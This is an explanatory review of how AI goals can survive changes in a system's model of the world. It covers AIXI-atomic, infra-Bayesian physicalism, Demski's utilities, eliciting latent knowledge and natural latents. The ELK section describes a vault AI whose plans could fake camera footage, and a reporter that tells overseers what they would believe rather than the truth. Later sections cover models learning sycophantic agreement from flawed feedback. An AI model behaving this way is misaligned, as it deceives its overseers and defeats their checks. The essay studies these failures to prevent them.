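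That appeal can work on people, who go on enjoying warm rooms whatever they believe about particles. Their feelings give them a fixed reference point when the theory changes. AIXI-atomic has no such feelings and isn't confused. It consistently applies a utility function about type-6 tokens, and would have no more reason to rescue our diamonds than people have to rescue the value of paperclips. Designers who want a machine to follow the rescue rule have to build the rule in beforehand, along with something for the machine to consult when an old term turns out to cover two different things.

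### An ontology general enough to keep

AIXI-atomic failed because its fixed ontology was too narrow. One possible remedy is an ontology so general that no discovery in physics could make the agent abandon it or distort its meaning. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel propose computation as that ontology. They assign value to the computations the universe carries out, not to its physical states. One hypothesis may describe the world as particles and another as fields, but each also implies something about which programs the universe runs and what those programs output. The utility function refers only to these programs and their outputs. (Kosoy and Appel write it as a loss function, with lower numbers preferred.) According to a reply under the post, the strategy solves the problem "by asserting that" this is the correct ontology and then looking for ways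 to translate other ontologies into it.

Kosoy and Appel considered and rejected a more obvious plan, in which each physical hypothesis would come with a map from its states to the ontology of the goal, such as a rule that picks out the paperclips in a world of quantum fields. But an agent of this kind gives more weight to simpler hypotheses, and once a hypothesis contains the word "paperclip", strange laws about paperclips become simple to state. Adding that a basic constant of physics will double if all the paperclips are red takes only a few extra bits. The agent would have to take this possibility seriously until it had evidence against it.

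Their own approach needs a test for whether the universe is running a given program. This test, called the bridge transform, checks whether the physical world would be different if the program had a different output. Suppose a program outputs either 0 or 1, and the agent doesn't know which. It believes that a lamp will be on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and with probability 0.2 if the output is 0. The two distributions differ by 0.7 in total variation, so the lamp provides a good deal of information about the output, and the transform gives a probability of at most 0.3 that the universe is not running the program. If the lamp behaved the same way for both outputs, that limit would be 1, and the agent would have no sign that the program was running.

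The test can show that a program is running but never that it isn't, because a closer look at the world might reveal some small effect that depends on the program's output. The test also fails for an ordinary Bayesian agent, which has a probability for every possible output. For such an agent, the transform gives roughly the result that every program is always running. Kosoy and Appel therefore use "infra-Bayesian" uncertainty, which is represented by sets of probability distributions, with no weights for how likely each distribution is to be right.

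To build a diamond maximizer this way, the designers choose a theory of physics and define diamond in it. The agent considers the histories the theory allows and works out which of them the real universe computes. Its score depends on which of those computed histories has the most diamond. Kosoy and Appel say that the designers could define diamond by its everyday physical and chemical properties, or by its molecular structure in quantum mechanics. The two definitions might agree in our universe but not in another, and choosing between them "is simply a matter of definition". This leaves the isotope question to the designers. Carbon-14 presumably counts if they define diamond by its chemistry, but it needn't if they specify the nucleus.

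Simulated diamonds seem to count too. A computer that simulates carbon chemistry in enough detail is carrying out the relevant computation, and the definition doesn't require the computer to be made of carbon. This is close to the reverse of AIXI-atomic, which treated even our diamonds as simulations and gave them no value. Since the best history sets the score, a single simulated universe packed with diamond might fully satisfy the agent's objective. An agent with ordinary hardware might still prefer to make real diamonds, because simulating one atom probably takes many atoms. But Arbital's diamond maximizer has unlimited computing power, so this would not deter it. Some people would say that this agent had achieved its goal, and others that it had only made detailed representations of diamonds.

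Kosoy and Appel consider a different consequence the most objectionable. Because the bridge transform can never rule out that a program is running, the loss function has to obey what they call the monotonicity principle, under which running more computations can never make things worse. The total destruction of the universe is then always the worst possible outcome, and adding a separate world, however miserable, can never be bad overall. This is acceptable for a diamond maximizer, since no world can contain less than zero diamond, but people can easily imagine worlds that are worse than nothing.

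Kosoy and Appel offer several replies. They find it most plausible that perfect physicalists would obey the principle, but that humans are not perfect physicalists and evolution gave them no reason to be. Other replies are that something is wrong with the formalism, or that people should accept the conclusion. They also argue that the practical damage might be small. An AI with a person's values, adjusted to fit the principle, would choose wrongly mainly when its only options were the end of everything and something even worse, and much must already have gone wrong for it to face that choice. This is some comfort, but it is an odd way to defend a theory of value. About a year later, one of them wrote that every solution they knew of still meant accepting something philosophically strange.

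Monotonicity might be fixable. A deeper worry is that the definition of diamond could fail even if the ontology of programs is permanent. The designers still have to define diamond in some theory of physics, and the universe may not compute that theory. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that the computations running in a given hypothesis "may or may not include the diamond-relevant" ones. If the designers use the atoms of 1900 and the universe computes only quantum fields, no history with diamond in it would be real, and the agent would have nothing to protect in our world. The goal would have failed much as it did for AIXI-atomic, even though the ontology survived. The best defense is probably to define diamond in an incomplete theory, which the framework can handle. A definition based on chemistry that said nothing about the insides of atoms could survive the discovery of nuclei. Kosoy and Appel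 leave open the problem of how to handle theories with built-in randomness.

### Preferences that don't start from physics

All these agents have a utility function that takes a complete description of the world, as physics or as computation, and returns a number. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski (2020) argues that rational preferences don't require such a function. He rejects "reductive utility", the view that a possible world is a full arrangement of the basic physical stuff and that utility is a computable function of worlds. On this view, if the universe is made of quarks and somebody values beauty, their utility function has to include a procedure for detecting beauty in arrangements of quarks. That procedure has to be rewritten whenever what counts as basic changes.

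Demski starts from the agent instead, using a theory that Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed in the twentieth century. Its basic objects are events, such as "there is a diamond on the table". Events can combine through "and", "or" and "not". Any event may allow further detail, and a fully detailed event, which would be a world, need not exist. Tables and quarks have equal standing, because the agent infers both from experience. The agent gives each event a probability P and a utility U directly, subject to rules of coherence. The main one says that if A and B cannot both happen, then

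U(A or B) = [P(A)·U(A) + P(B)·U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

The value of a vague event is the average value of the more specific events it covers, weighted by how likely they are. Nobody has to calculate the value of the diamond on the table from the positions of its particles. When the agent learns about nuclei, it gains new events to assign probabilities and values to, but "there is a diamond on the table" keeps its meaning and its value.

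In the carbon-14 case, suppose the agent values a diamond at 10, then learns that a given diamond is light with probability 0.99 and heavy with probability 0.01. It could value both kinds at 10, or it could value the light kind at 10.1 and the heavy kind at 0.1, since 0.99 × 10.1 + 0.01 × 0.1 is also 10. Both assignments are coherent and preserve the old value of a diamond exactly, but the second makes heavy diamonds nearly worthless. So Demski's approach removes the need to translate the old preferences, but it doesn't produce the new ones.

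Demski's second argument is about computability. A task might be worth 10 if the agent ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. A program that reads through the history of the world can confirm that the agent pressed the button, but it can't confirm that the agent never does, because it would have to read forever. So this preference, though it looks reasonable, is not a computable function of worlds. An agent with utilities over events needs only a probability that it will press the button at some point, which it lowers a little each day that it doesn't.

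A reviewer of Demski's post agreed that the problem of ontology is real but thought the Jeffrey–Bolker theory "only offers some hint of a solution at best". A full solution would have to specify the language in which events are stated and how the agent revises the events' values as it learns, then prove that such agents do well. The reviewer also gave a counterexample to the argument about computability. Suppose someone picks a program at random and presses the button if and when it halts. No algorithm can compute the probability that the button gets pressed, so an agent that works with events is no better off.

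Demski answers both points with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to statements not yet proved or refuted. An agent could revise its expectations freely, as long as no simple betting strategy could exploit them. But he concedes that such an agent might put off pressing the button forever while always expecting to press it soon. Its preferences would be coherent, but its designers would be unhappy with its behavior, and some kind of feedback from people would have to correct it.

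### What people do when their own ontology changes

Wei Dai's *Ontological crisis in humans* (2012) begins with a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. A prankster upgrades its model of the world to modern particle physics. The robot's utility function takes a list of household objects with shapes and colors as input, so it crashes when it receives particles instead. People have learned the same physics without crashing. One commenter, for example, reported no difficulty eating apples after learning that they are made of atoms. Dai thinks this is because people never really made the upgrade. In his account, they keep an everyday model made up of Self, Other People and Dumb Matter, along with the values tied to it, and consult physics only when they need a better prediction.

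This is a good description of how people manage in practice, and it resembles Demski's agent, which can value a table without first reducing it to quarks. Dai doubts that it will always work. Someone with a huge number of copies running on different hardware, or a group of minds merged without clear boundaries, would not fit the categories Self and Other People, and neither category specifies how to handle such cases.

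Loss of religious faith is the usual example of a human ontological crisis, but Dai doubts that it is a severe one, because the believer's model loses its gods but keeps the same people and objects. A commenter pointed out that the effect on values could still be enormous. Someone who derived every duty from the premise that we ought to do what God wants now has no premises left. Which of them is right depends on the believer, since very little has to change for someone like Pärnpuu's believer, who goes on helping the poor for a different reason.

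For the person with the single premise, Arbital lists three responses: despair, finding the nearest thing to God and obeying that, or returning to the moral feelings that existed before the theory. It prefers the last but grants that all three are consistent. It also gives a reason to be careful about returning to earlier feelings. Belief in souls that God created equal seems to have helped turn people against slavery, so anyone who discarded every moral conclusion reached through a factual mistake might have to discard their opposition to slavery too. Few people would consider the result more faithful to their values.

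One of Dai's commenters argued that the old values do determine the new ones. A definite process leads from the world to a person's picture of it, and another leads from that picture to a judgment of value. Together, they mean that the person's values already apply to the real world, whatever it is made of. This explains why judgments about ordinary cases change so little when the physics is revised. But the process also includes the person's errors, so a convincing fake would count as a diamond. In new cases, the judgment can also depend on how the person encounters the object. A buyer might value a carbon-14 diamond highly on sight, because it looks like any other, and change their mind on hearing a Geiger counter.

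Dai allows that no answer may be correct. Evolution assembled human models of the world piecemeal, so there may be no translation principled enough to satisfy people who dislike moral arbitrariness, and nihilism may then be justified. Another commenter worried instead that too many translations would pass, and called the problem "severely underdetermined". If the robot only has to keep collecting change in the kind of house it was built for, many utility functions over particles would work.

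The second diagnosis fits the cases better. Warm rooms, apples and carbon-12 diamonds carry over under any sensible translation. Choices arise when an old term covered several properties that always occurred together and the new ontology separates them. Bayesian Investor's *Ontological Crises* (2018) observes that discussions usually use examples with a fairly obvious resolution. They therefore tend to understate how often such choices arise. A commenter on Dai's post raised a less obvious case, wondering what would become of equality once minds could run on computers. Somebody who believes that everyone's views should have equal weight has never had to say whether that means one vote per person or one vote per mind. If a voter makes a thousand copies of themselves, the two rules differ by a thousand votes, and a complete theory of physics would not determine which rule the believer had meant.

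## Extending human judgments to cases people cannot check

People can recognize a diamond in a jeweler's window without a theory of physics. Instead of defining "diamond" for a system built to maximize diamonds, designers could therefore label example situations according to whether the diamond is safe. The system would use its own richer model of the world to extend those labels to new situations. The labels would give it a fixed reference, but they cover only situations that people can judge, and a powerful system is most useful and most dangerous in situations that people can't.

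### A vault with one camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with a vast array of sensors and moving parts. The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't operate the machinery, so an AI system does. A trained model, the predictor, takes the current video and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. The system uses the two models to rate many action sequences, then carries out the one with the best rating.

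The search may find a sequence of actions that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera, since the resulting video also looks good. But to predict the false picture correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations, because the picture depends on it. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training a model to report facts of this kind that people cannot see. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them because a clever enough plan might fool every camera, and the owner would have to keep adding sensors to guard the diamond against the vault's own AI.

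"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" considers adding a second output to the predictor, a reporter that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. People would train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the answer. For example, a weak AI could run the vault, so that any tampering would be obvious. The hope is that the reporter would then also answer honestly in harder cases.

At least two reporters are consistent with such training. Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The direct translator finds the diamond in the predictor's variables and sets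 the person's variable to match. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from only the actions and the video, and reports that. The table shows how each reporter would answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?"

| What happens | What the video shows | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | The diamond on its pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
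| A thief walks out with the diamond | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief tapes a photograph over the lens and takes the diamond | A crooked photograph | No | No | No |
| A thief feeds the camera a flawless false picture and takes the diamond | The diamond on its pedestal | None | No | Yes |

Both reporters match every label, so the labels can't determine which one training will produce. If training produces the human simulator, a plan that ends with the flawless false picture gets a perfect rating, and the search is as likely to choose that plan as before.

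Suppose people label 1,000 cases and get three wrong because the camera images are misleading. The direct translator's answers will differ from those three labels, while the human simulator's will match all 1,000, so training that minimizes error will favor the simulator.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved formal versions of both observations in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if it gives the value that the agent itself considers most probable. Their results cover any evaluator, human or not, that rewards the answers it believes to be true. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training in a pattern that an agent can learn, every agent that earns the maximum reward in all circumstances simulates the evaluator. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, training may still produce a simulator, provided that the evaluator would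 make mistakes elsewhere.

The theorem about perfect evaluators applies to training that doesn't favor any one agent among those that perform equally well. Real training does, since neural networks tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones. The theorem therefore shows that a simulator is possible, but not how likely it is. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so the difficulty exists even without a difference in ontology. They ask what an honest answer would be if a question concerned something absent from the agent's model.

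Researchers have looked for ways to make training more likely to produce the direct translator. One idea is to test whether a reporter helps predict what people will say, since a human simulator should. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gave a counterexample, a simulator so scrambled that it gives little help. Unscrambling it could be much harder than learning to predict people from scratch. A preference for simple reporters may not help either. A commenter on *Implications of automated ontology identification* pointed out that a simulator has to contain a model of a person, but a translator may have to convert from a very large and sophisticated predictor.

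### A reporter that can always go one case further

In that article, Alex Flint and co-authors suppose somebody has solved the problem and ask what would follow. They start with an easy set, the cases that people can judge perfectly. An automated ontology identifier takes a predictor and labels from the easy set, and returns a reporter with two guarantees. The reporter is conservative, meaning it never answers yes when the truth is no, although it may answer no when the truth is yes. It is also helpful, meaning it answers yes to at least one case outside the easy set.

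These guarantees can be applied repeatedly to cover more cases. Someone could add the new cases to the easy set, train another predictor on different sensor data, and find a reporter that is conservative and helpful relative to the larger set. A combination that answers yes whenever any of its reporters does would still be conservative, because none of them answers yes wrongly. As long as people keep finding suitable predictors, the process can continue until every case is answered correctly.

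Flint and co-authors doubt that automated ontology identifiers can exist, because extending a concept to an unfamiliar situation depends on what people want from it. In one example from the discussion, a surgical robot turns a pet dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog's organs all work, but it can't digest any food on Earth, so it starves. A mirrored diamond, by contrast, would be as good as the original. A predictor might well predict that the dog will starve, but whether a perfectly formed animal that can't digest food counts as "healthy" depends on why people ask. The labels contain only answers to factual questions, so it is unclear where the reporter could have learned what people value. Flint and co-authors acknowledge that they have no formal proof.

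Some commenters replied that ambiguous cases need no true answer. If a plan disassembles the diamond molecule by molecule and rebuilds it, there may be no fact about whether the same diamond is in the vault. The reporter can answer "ambiguous", and the planner can look for another plan for which the answer is clearly yes. Flint and co-authors had limited the argument to cases with objective answers, so completing the process would not require settling the rest. They responded that knowing when to stop also requires knowledge of values. For example, moving or rotating a dog is harmless, and a person who had never heard of molecular handedness would have no reason to mark mirroring it as doubtful.

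The commenters seem to be right about the vault. The planner needs only one plan that clearly keeps the diamond safe, and an overcautious reporter would make the owner miss some good plans but not lose the diamond. But the reporter still needs a test for unfamiliar situations, and a test strict enough to catch every mirrored dog might reject nearly everything that people can't already judge.

The guarantees are a weaker point in the argument. If each round of new labels is 99 percent likely to be right, given that the earlier ones were, the chance that all of them are right after 100 rounds is about 37 percent. One commenter suggested letting confidence fall as cases get further from the original labels, which would remove the paradox. Another pointed out that a single new case can add little, since a program that classifies Hungarian essays could extend its reach forever by learning each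 time to ignore one more blank space at the end of the text. Flint and co-authors agreed that they might need a stronger guarantee, covering some percentage of the remaining cases.

### Asking which continuation people meant

If a concept could be extended in several ways, a system could find the candidates and ask people to choose. This is part of a program that the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong calls concept extrapolation. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer he co-wrote, defines it as the ability to take a concept, feature or goal defined in one context and extend it safely to a more general one. In the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022), he explains that an old concept sometimes has one successor and sometimes several. For example, the everyday idea of hot and cold led both to temperature in physics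 and to the neuroscience of how warm people feel.

In a simple test using the video game CoinRun, an agent trains on levels where a coin always lies at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same rewards. When the coin is somewhere else, an ordinary agent runs past it. Armstrong and his colleagues built an algorithm that explores the new levels without any reward and finds both readings of the goal. It can then pursue both, or show a person one picture for each reading and ask which deserves the reward. They measured success against a crude agent that only moves and jumps to the right. The ordinary agent beat this crude agent by a small margin. Pursuing both goals doubled that margin, and asking a person one question increased it more than fourfold.

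For the vault, the two readings are "the diamond is there" and "the video shows a diamond". The system could look for a situation in which they differ, such as the last row of the table, and ask about it. A CoinRun player can see the difference between the pictures, but the vault's owner would see a diamond on a pedestal either way. The system would have to explain in words that the picture was false, which is what the direct translator was meant to provide. Asking works better when people can easily understand the difference and only have to decide whether it matters to them. Examples are whether a carbon-14 diamond counts, and the case of the mirrored dog, as long as the system mentions that the dog won't be able to eat.

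Armstrong has since put more emphasis on how a system describes a case. In *Value generalisation 2*, he recalls the story that Plato defined man as a featherless biped and Diogenes answered by holding up a plucked chicken. Someone told only that Diogenes was gripping a small, pale fellow too stupid to be human would still conclude that the fellow was human. Armstrong gave this description to the language model Claude 5 Fable and got the same answer.

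Armstrong thinks language models are already good at weighing the features of a case once someone has picked the right ones. They lack the ability to notice that a situation is unfamiliar and to choose the features that matter. Noticing alone would be valuable, because the system could then stop and bring in a person. Armstrong hasn't disclosed all the details of his plan, so it is hard to assess. He concedes that he probably couldn't improve how an AI system extends human values without making it more capable in other ways.

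### Correcting for what people believed

Another approach accepts that people will sometimes rate situations wrongly, and tries to work out what they thought they were rating. In an early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, so the robot got credit for the wrong behavior. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes crediting the behavior people believed they saw.

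They describe each possible history ξ of the world by a list of numbers, λ(ξ), which gives the strength of each feature that a person cares about. The rule that assigns these lists is the person's ontology. The person also has a list of weights, R, for how much they like each feature. The true value of a history is

G(ξ) = λ(ξ) · R,

where the dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. The person doesn't see the history itself, only an observation o, such as a video, from which they form beliefs ε(o) about the features. Their rating of the observation is ε(o) · R.

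Suppose the owner of a vault cares about two features, whether the diamond is in the vault and whether the door is damaged. In one case, a thief breaks the door, takes the diamond and leaves a flawless fake image. The truth is (0, 1), but the owner believes (1, 0) and gives a rating of 10. In another case, the video accurately shows the diamond and a broken door, so the owner believes (1, 1) and gives a rating of 7. Ordinary training would give the theft a value of 10. If the system knows what the owner believed, it can infer a weight of 10 for the diamond and −3 for the damage, which makes the theft worth −3. The owner's rating of the theft is accurate evidence of the owner's values, even though the owner was wrong about what happened.

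Human ratings can be extended to histories people cannot check whenever the true feature list of every history is a weighted sum of lists that people believe on seeing some observation. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the ratings determine the value of every history, and they prove that this condition makes the model complete. If a door is off camera and its owner always assumes that it is intact, no rating depends on the weight for damage, so the system can't tell how bad a broken door is.

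Nobody can write down a real person's list of features. Lang and Forré therefore let the system use a different and perhaps much longer list, as long as a linear ontology translation connects the two. This means that each of the person's features is a weighted sum of the system's features. The translation must also be compatible with the person's beliefs. If λ̂ and ε̂ are the system's versions of λ and ε, it is enough that one table of weights, Φ, satisfies

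λ(ξ) = Φ λ̂(ξ) and ε(o) = Φ ε̂(o)

for every history and every observation. A system might have separate features for a diamond on the pedestal, a diamond elsewhere in the vault and a false image on the camera. The owner's feature "diamond in the vault" is then the sum of the two diamond features, with a weight of zero on the false image.

Nobody has to know Φ, because if it exists, some set of weights on the system's features reproduces all of the person's values and ratings. If the system's model is also complete, the ratings determine the value of every history. However, meeting one condition can make the other harder to meet. A longer list of features is more likely to include everything that people care about, but determining all the weights then takes a wider variety of beliefs. For instance, the weight on false images stays unknown unless people have rated some videos in which they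 noticed one.

The most demanding assumption is that the system knows what people believe when they see each observation. If it wrongly assumed that the owner had seen through the flawless picture, it would attribute the rating of 10 to the false image and learn to produce more false images. The method therefore needs a good human simulator, but uses it to interpret ratings instead of to answer questions. Lang and Forré also assume that people can put a number on every observation, and that value is a weighted sum of features. They point out that a model with "goodness" as its only feature would satisfy the mathematics, but specifying it would require knowing people's values in advance. The approach is useful only if beliefs are easier to find out than values. That seems plausible for the vault, since anyone can ask the owner whether the video shows a real diamond. Lang and Forré suggest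 that large pretrained models could supply the features and the beliefs, but this proposal is preliminary and they have not tested it.

### What models learn from flawed feedback

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler way to use knowledge about the evaluator. The researchers trained a small language model to judge users' answers to one-digit addition problems. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, while accepting one earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how much the simulated evaluator favored agreement. In one version, the prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was. After training, the researchers told the model its evaluator was not suggestible at all, a level that did not appear in training.

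Without the descriptions, the model wrongly agreed 47.9 percent of the time, about the same as before training (47.4 percent). With them, the average fell to 21.6 percent, but results varied widely. The descriptions worked well in six of the nine runs, while in the other three the model continued to agree as it had before.

The comparison is less impressive than it looks. If the rewards for accepting a wrong answer were spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, they averaged 1, the same as the reward for rejecting it, so a model that couldn't tell the evaluators apart had no incentive to change. The successful runs are still encouraging, because the models extended what they had learned to a better evaluator than any they had trained with. In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model on politically slanted writing. Labelling the slant raised the model's even-handedness score from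 49.8 to 64.8 percent, but it had scored 82.0 percent before training on any of the slanted text.

*Represented but misread* (2026) comes closer to testing which reporter results from training. It argues that post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, changes how the model reads out what it represents. The researchers fine-tuned versions of an open model, OLMo 2 7B, on 20,000 conversations plus 1,994 judgments about whether a person or an AI had written a text. Some versions were given correct labels, some labels that followed a stereotype about formality, and others random labels.

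The researchers also trained a probe on the original model. A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a network's activations, and this one read whether news was written by an AI or a human. They then measured how closely each version's answers about short chats followed the probe. A model whose answers follow the probe behaves like a direct translator, while one whose answers follow the stereotype simulates the people who believe it. The researchers can tell these apart because they know who wrote each text, but the vault's owner has no such record.

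Researchers can also leave out human labels, so that there are no human mistakes to copy. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that training without them can match or exceed human supervision on a variety of tasks, including training a general-purpose assistant. An earlier, related method used only simple logical consistency to search a model for latent knowledge. Consistency alone can't pick out the direct translator, because an owner fooled by the camera also has consistent beliefs: the diamond is on its pedestal, nobody has taken it, and the vault is working.

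## Concepts that carry over from one model to another

People can label only the cases they can judge, but a model's predictions cover many more. If a system must keep predicting the same things after it replaces its ontology, the new ontology might have to contain some of the old concepts, and a goal stated in those concepts would survive.

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine gave reasons to doubt that predictions determine concepts. In his best-known example, a linguist hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "attached part of a rabbit", and the speakers would use it on the same occasions either way. In 1975 he similarly suggested that every scientific theory may have a rival that contradicts it but agrees with it about everything anyone could observe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific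 Theory* uses the term "contrastive underdetermination" for the milder claim that the evidence for one theory may also support others.

The problem also arises in ordinary statistics. Factor analysis explains many test scores with a few hidden factors, such as verbal ability. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, treats factor analysis as a minimal model of networks that learn representations, and argues that the factors stay partly indeterminate even when researchers know how many there are. Similarly, according to *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, a person and a network could agree about what real images look like and still have "wildly different internals".

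Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove conditions under which a latent variable in one model must also be recoverable from the other.

### Mediation and redundancy

The setting has two agents, Alice and Bob, who reason with probabilities. Both make the same predictions about two observables, X₁ and X₂, which might be two regions of space or two periods of time. Each agent explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with a latent variable. Alice wants to be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knows the value of his can work out hers.

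In a sealed tank of gas that has settled to an even temperature, X₁ is the exact state of the molecules in a chunk at the left end, and X₂ is the exact state of the molecules in a chunk at the right end. Someone who measures the left chunk can predict the average speed of the molecules in the right chunk. Alice explains this with a latent Λ, the temperature, which has two properties.

- Mediation: the observables are independent given the latent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). Once Alice knows the temperature, the molecules on the left tell her nothing more about those on the right.
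- Redundancy: each observable alone determines the latent, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Alice can work out the temperature from either chunk.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent with both properties natural. Either property is easy to get without the other. For example, a complete list of the molecules in the tank would mediate, and a latent that never varied would be redundant. A natural latent has to contain all the information the two chunks share and nothing else. Temperature meets this standard approximately, since a finite chunk of gas gives a slightly uncertain reading.

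### Why a mediator determines any redundant latent

The central theorem is that if M is any mediator and R is any redundant latent over the same observables, then M determines R. With two observables, X₁ and X₂ are independent given M, so anything they have in common must pass through M. Either one alone is enough to work out R, so R is something they have in common, and M must therefore determine it.

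Real latents meet the conditions only roughly, so the theorem needs a version with errors. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* recasts the argument in terms of entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits (a fair coin toss has one bit). For two observables, the result is

H(R | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂).

The left side is the uncertainty about R that remains given M. The first term on the right is the information that X₁ and X₂ share given M, which is zero for a perfect mediator. The other two terms are the uncertainty about R that remains given X₁ alone and given X₂ alone.

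In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. M is the bias, and R is the median of the first batch, which for coin flips is the side that came up more often. The flips are independent given the bias, so the first term is zero. The second batch usually has the same majority as the first, but knowing it still leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about R.

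A rough calculation explains the size of this number. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the majority is in doubt only if the bias is within 0.03 of one-half. That band covers 6 percent of the possible biases, and inside it the majority is about as uncertain as a fair toss, so the average uncertainty is roughly 0.06 bits.

Wentworth and Lorell count the error of 0.058 once for each batch and conclude that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. But the first batch determines its own median exactly, so its error is zero and the bound falls to 0.058, an improvement they leave as an exercise. Calculating the uncertainty directly from the bias gives about 0.041 bits, so the bound is correct but somewhat loose, even in a very simple case.

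### What Alice can guarantee

The translation theorem follows from this one. Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of X₁ and X₂, and both of their latents mediate. Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses, if and only if her latent is natural.

In one direction, if Alice's latent is natural, then it is redundant, meaning she can work it out from either X₁ or X₂ alone. Bob makes the same predictions, so the two methods also agree in his model. Because his latent is a mediator, it determines hers.

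For the converse, suppose Alice has her guarantee. Bob may use any mediator as his latent, and X₁ is a mediator because X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. If Bob uses X₁, the guarantee implies that X₁ determines Alice's latent. The same argument with X₂ shows that X₂ determines it too. Alice's latent is therefore redundant, and since it already mediates, it is natural.

The proof also holds even if Bob's ontology has no word for temperature and simply lists every molecule at the left end of the tank. Translation then means calculating the temperature from the list. This works in only one direction, because the list can't be recovered from the temperature, but that is the direction needed to carry an old goal into a new ontology. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

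Alice may have no natural latent to use. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ obey some strict rule, f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), and are otherwise unrelated. Suppose two witnesses answer the same yes-or-no question, each says yes half the time, and their answers agree 90 percent of the time. A constant latent explains none of the 0.53 bits of information their answers share. Using one witness's answer as the latent explains all of it, but knowing only the other witness's answer leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the latent. No deterministic function of the answers does much better.

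### Latents that people can only estimate

Carol's example illustrates the first theorem but not the second. The majority is redundant, or nearly so, but it doesn't mediate, because a first batch with 900 heads predicts a second with about 900, and knowing only that most flips were heads doesn't. The bias does mediate, but it can't be determined exactly from any batch. If Carol rounded it to the nearest tenth, her two batches would usually give the same figure, but they would still share information that the rounded figure leaves out.

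Wentworth and Lorell have a weaker notion for such cases, the stochastic natural latent. A commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gives the example of a mirror that fogs at certain temperatures and a person who gets goose pimples at about the same ones. Someone who has looked at the mirror learns almost nothing more about the temperature from the person's skin, and vice versa. Both show whether the temperature is in the range where the mirror fogs, though not its exact value. Whether it is in that range is an ordinary natural latent.

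Wentworth and Lorell hoped to prove that every approximate stochastic natural latent has a deterministic counterpart of this kind. The proof they published in 2025 had a fatal flaw. In August 2026 Lorell proved the claim with the help of language models, and the proof checker Lean verifies the proof. *Redux: Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* (2026) shows that the total error of the deterministic latent is at most a constant times that of the stochastic one. The constant was 1,771 at first, and readers soon reduced it to 96.

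The size of the constant matters in practice. If the stochastic errors add up to 0.01 bits, a constant of 96 allows deterministic errors of 0.96 bits, almost enough to lose a yes-or-no fact completely. Lorell's numerical tests suggest that the true constant is around 2, which would allow only 0.02 bits.

### Two goals, and a fact that one letter contains

Natural latents could preserve the goal of de Blanc's first agent, which had to keep a region at a certain temperature after its model of physics no longer included atoms. If the region holds gas in equilibrium, and the old and new models make the same predictions about two separated chunks of it, then any latent that the new model uses to explain the connection between the chunks determines the temperature. The designers can state the utility function in terms of temperature and apply it to whatever value the new latent implies, without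 having to find atoms in the new model.

Now suppose the goal is to carry out the instructions in a sealed letter. The only copy is in a drawer, and only its late author knew what it says. Let X₁ be the contents of the drawer and X₂ the rest of the house. The wording can't be inferred from X₂, so it is not redundant. Bob can explain everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, such as dust and damp, with a latent that omits the wording. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* has a simpler version, in which Alice draws green and purple lines and sends Bob only the green ones, and Bob adds his own purple lines. The green lines are a natural latent over the two pictures, but Alice's purple lines appear only in hers.

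Alice could choose different observables, such as the letter today and the letter tomorrow. If nobody disturbs the drawer, both have the same wording, so the wording is redundant over time. But if the letter burns tonight, the drawer will contain no usable trace of it tomorrow. The letter's instructions then exist in only one place at one time, and the theorem can't guarantee that a new ontology will include them.

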